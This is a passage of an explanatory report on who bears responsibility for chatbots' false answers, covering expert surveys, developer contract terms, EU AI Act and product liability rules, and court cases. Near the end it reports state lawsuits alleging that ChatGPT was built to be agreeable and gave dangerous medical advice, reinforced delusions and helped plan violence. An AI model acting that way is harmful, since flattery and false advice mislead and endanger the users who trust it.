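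The profile is voluntary, and because each organisation chooses its own tolerance for risk, it can adopt all of the profile without making its systems more accurate. The profile helps reduce errors mainly indirectly, by giving developers, deployers and testers a shared list of risks so that they are less likely to overlook one.

Common definitions help only if they include the errors that matter to users. A tester who counted only confabulations would probably pass a true answer that omits a deadline. In the election study, counting only confabulations would have cut the share of English answers counted as faulty from 29% to about 12%. A standard for public information services should therefore require testers to report omissions as well, with a separate figure for each kind of error.

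## How responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and others

An outside tester can find an error, but only somebody with access to the model, the documents or the service can correct it. That access is often split between organisations. If the invented office's assistant gives a resident the wrong deadline, the office can blame the model, the developer can blame the office's pages, and both can point to the notice that told the resident to check the answer.

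### Two surveys of experts

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing 24 risks from AI. Their survey is the most direct evidence of what specialists think. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). Experts combined all three in one score from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible".

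The experts gave developers of general-purpose models median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. They gave "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) scores in the same range on most risks. Deployers scored lower, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Users and people affected by AI generally scored 3 or less, although the experts rated these two groups the most vulnerable.

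Two actors can both be "primarily responsible" for the same risk, because these scores are not shares of a fixed total. The scores also don't show why an expert chose them. An expert might give a regulator a 5 because it ought to act, and give a developer the same score because it is able to act. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these reasons, and that disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values, which more data would not settle. The panel's views may also have been skewed, since only nine members worked for leading AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a large deployer, funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

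Two of the 24 risks relate closely to inaccurate outputs. The first is "false or misleading information", in which 71 of the experts reported expertise. Its severity score, 3.44 out of 5, was the fifth highest. But the experts' comments on it mention scams, wartime propaganda and false trade statistics that go viral, so the score is weak evidence of how serious a wrong licence fee is.

The second is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably. One expert argued that the deployer is primarily responsible here because it decides whether a system suits a use. The same expert raised the developer's score after reading other comments, reasoning that developers must tell deployers clearly what a model can do and reduce its rare failures, since a deployer that chose reasonably should not have to answer for those.

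In 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether 27 measures by developers would reduce four large-scale risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% of experts agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. Support was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits before release.

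Neither survey ranked measures for reducing hallucination. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures work, and Uuk and colleagues did not ask about false answers or about anything a deployer might do. Uuk and colleagues also had their experts assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it. The surveys therefore support giving developers and regulators a large role in managing AI risk generally, but they do not show which of the invented office's 400 daily errors the office is responsible for.

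### What each party can do and know

The main argument for holding developers responsible is scale. Suppose 1,000 offices like the invented one use the same model, and it misreads a passage 140 times a day at each. If the developer's next version prevents a quarter of these errors, 35,000 fewer people a day get a wrong answer, and no office has to do anything. One expert consulted by Saeri and colleagues compared developers to social media platforms, where individuals are responsible for the falsehoods they share but the platform is the best place to intervene.

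Developers can reduce inaccurate outputs but often lack the information they need to do so. They can't know that visitor permits last 90 days at one office and 60 at another, or that a mistake about one benefit harms a resident far more than a mistake about opening hours. They also have a weak incentive, because a more cautious model gives fewer right answers and mostly helps people who are not their customers.

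As the deployer, the office knows its own rules, sees the questions residents ask, and can estimate the harm from each kind of mistake. It also chose to use a language model and saves staff time as a result. One expert, writing about privacy, argued that responsibility should follow control, and that the deployer selects the suppliers, designs the flow of data and is the only party with a direct relationship with users. The same reasoning applies to accuracy, but only as far as the deployer has control. A law firm that subscribes to a research tool controls very little of it. Another expert gave the example of a bank whose fraud detection gets worse because the underlying model has changed.

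Users can notice some mistakes that neither the developer nor the deployer can see. For example, a resident who moved house last month may spot that an answer assumes she did not. One expert, discussing discrimination, favoured giving users more responsibility and compared models to knives. The expert said that if manufacturers had to answer for every stabbing, they would make only blunt knives. The comparison fits false answers badly, because someone who misuses a knife knows what it will do, while a resident who acts on a false deadline does not know that it is false.

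How much checking to expect of users therefore depends on who they are. Lawyers have the training and the databases to verify the cases they cite, but a resident who asks about a benefit usually has neither. Asylum claimants cannot check the Home Office's AI summaries because they never see them.

Regulators can change everyone else's incentives. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because a company that slows down for safety falls behind its competitors. Regulation, liability and compulsory insurance would make companies pay for harm that now falls on others. But governments face the same pressure. The experts rated failures of governance among the more severe risks, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the two groups with the most responsibility, developers and governments, could weaken at the same time. They also warn that when many actors share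 responsibility, none of them may take it.

One way to avoid that is to assign responsibility for each cause of error separately. The table does this for the office's 400 daily errors, using the invented breakdown from the discussion of retrieval.

| Cause | Wrong answers a day (invented) | Who can correct it | Who is best placed to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guidance page is out of date | 120 | Office | Staff who know that the rule has changed |
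| The right passage does not reach the model | 100 | Office, if it built the search | Office, from its logs |
| The model misreads or overstates a passage | 140 | Developer; the office can also check answers before release | Office, by comparing answers with passages |
| The link does not support the claim | 40 | Office | Office, or a resident who opens the link |

The office can correct the causes of 260 of the 400 errors (65%) without the developer's help. This is nearly the reverse of the experts' ranking. The two are compatible because the experts were thinking of risks such as cyberattacks, where the model itself is the danger, while the office's assistant relies on documents that the office maintains. For a general chatbot that answers from memory, the developer would be responsible for nearly every error, and is usually the deployer as well.

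The last column also matters because a developer cannot correct misreadings that nobody reports. Participants in NIST's workshops could not agree on who should monitor for errors. In this example, the office has to do most of the monitoring, even for errors that the developer must correct.

### How contracts shift the burden

A contract can make one party bear the losses from errors that only the other could have prevented. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of use of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI to find out whether developers gave guarantees to the businesses at the end of the supply chain. Some people had argued that the EU needed to regulate only those businesses, because they would then demand guarantees from developers.

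All five companies supplied their services "as is", with whatever faults they had, disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damage. At least four capped any remaining liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Anthropic's terms went furthest in making customers liable. Businesses that used its models through its programming interface had to compensate Anthropic for essentially any claim connected with that use, even if they had kept to the terms.

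A liability cap can leave the office bearing most of the loss from a developer's update. Suppose a new model version adds 150 wrong answers a day, each costing a resident $100, and the office takes 60 days to notice. The loss is $900,000. If the contract limits the developer's liability to the $300,000 the office has paid, the office could recover at most a third of the loss, and probably nothing if the contract also excludes indirect losses. Residents never signed the contract, so the cap does not bind them and they may still have a claim against the office, even though it neither made the change nor knew about it.

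The 2023 terms have since changed. Within months of the review, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, taking back part of the burden. But these promises do not protect a deployer whose assistant gives false information, such as an invented deadline. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 still left customers to judge whether outputs suited their purpose, and required them to warn users to check factual statements independently.

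The institute doubted that small businesses could negotiate better terms, but a government buying for hundreds of offices is in a stronger position. Even a government probably could not get a warranty of accuracy, because the developer does not control the documents. The developer could agree to narrower terms on what it does control, such as giving notice before changing a model, keeping the old version available long enough for the office to retest, and telling all its customers about a fault that one of them reports.

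### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Legislation can impose duties that customers lack the power to negotiate. The AI Act divides these duties mainly between deployers and providers, its term for those who put a system on the market. The table gives the dates for the duties most relevant to accuracy. These dates reflect the July 2026 amendments described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

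| Who | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model and inform businesses that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
| Providers and deployers | Support their staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Providers of systems that deal directly with people | Make clear that the person is dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks, achieve and declare a suitable level of accuracy, supply instructions, monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
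| Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, tell the provider about serious problems, keep logs | The same two dates |

The first high-risk date covers uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, which had been due to come under the rules in August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The later date is for products such as medical devices and machinery. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish technical standards, and that providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to comply. The duty to support staff's understanding of AI was not delayed. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the duty to disclose that a system is AI was not delayed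 either.

For high-risk systems, the division of duties follows the reasons for holding each party responsible quite closely. Providers must supply the information that only they have, including the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, because deployers can't oversee a system without knowing its limits. Deployers must monitor the system in operation and pass on what they see, which providers need to meet their own monitoring duty.

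A deployer can also become a provider. If the office were in the EU and used a general-purpose model to decide who qualifies for a benefit, it would turn the model into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The developer of an existing system normally has to help whoever converts it to a high-risk use, but it can avoid that duty by clearly ruling out such uses in advance, for example in its usage policy. The deployer may then have duties that it cannot meet without the developer's knowledge.

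The Act requires very little for the current assistant, which only answers general enquiries. Residents must know that they are dealing with AI, and staff need some training. No article limits the error rate. The Act relies on regulators and fines, so a resident who loses a benefit because of a false answer cannot claim compensation under it.

### Product liability

A separate law, the revised EU Product Liability Directive, covers compensation and is due to apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a faulty component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so an injured person may be able to claim against a model's developer as well as the company that built a service on it. Neither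 can use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Without these rules, few patients could show why a model gave them the wrong dose.

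But the directive covers only some losses, and most of those that the invented office's assistant causes are not among them.

| Invented loss from an AI system's error | Type of loss | Within the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient follows a wrong dose and falls ill | Personal injury | Yes, if the court accepts that the product was defective |
| A faulty assistant destroys a family's photographs | Private data | Yes, on the same condition |
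| A resident misses a deadline and loses a £900 benefit | Purely financial | No |
| A company loses its sales records | Data used for professional purposes | No |

The condition in the first row may be hard to meet. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. The revised directive similarly treats software as a product but not information. If a chatbot gives a false dose, the dose is information, but a claimant would argue that the software that invented it is defective. Courts have not yet decided whether that argument succeeds under the new rules.

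Someone with a purely financial loss has to rely on national law, which usually means showing that a company was careless or broke a contract. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the actual rule, which did not allow claims after travel.

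Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

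The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot was probably not a modern language model, given the decision's date. The reasoning would still apply to the invented office's assistant, which also answers on the deployer's website and links to the deployer's pages. The decision does not address whether a deployer could recover the money from a supplier, because no supplier took part in the case.

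In May 2025, a court in Georgia, in the United States, ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon established that the claim was false, and never published it. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless or that Walters had suffered any loss.

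The two rulings differ mainly because Moffatt believed the answer and spent money on it, whereas the journalist did not believe what ChatGPT wrote about Walters. The Georgia court gave weight to warnings, but in the experiments general warnings did little to change what people decided, so a notice can protect a company in court even if it protects few of its users.

Courts elsewhere have been less lenient. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had made a false statement about how the German campaign group Campact was funded. Such an injunction is useful against a falsehood that a model keeps repeating, because it requires the developer to stop the repetition, but somebody has to notice each new false statement and take it to court separately.

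Larger cases now involve medical advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports a private suit accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect people who ask about their health. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then gave users dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped some plan violence.

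The states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). This lets them challenge how OpenAI presented its product as well as particular answers. Iowa's attorney general accuses the company of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is safe. On that theory, a developer could be liable for encouraging more trust than its product deserves, even if nobody could have prevented every false answer.

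OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It described parental controls, break reminders and protections for young users, but did not address the allegation about medical advice. The states' claims are still allegations. Even if they succeed, the rulings may not help a deployer in the office's position, because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the service, so there was no other company to share the blame.
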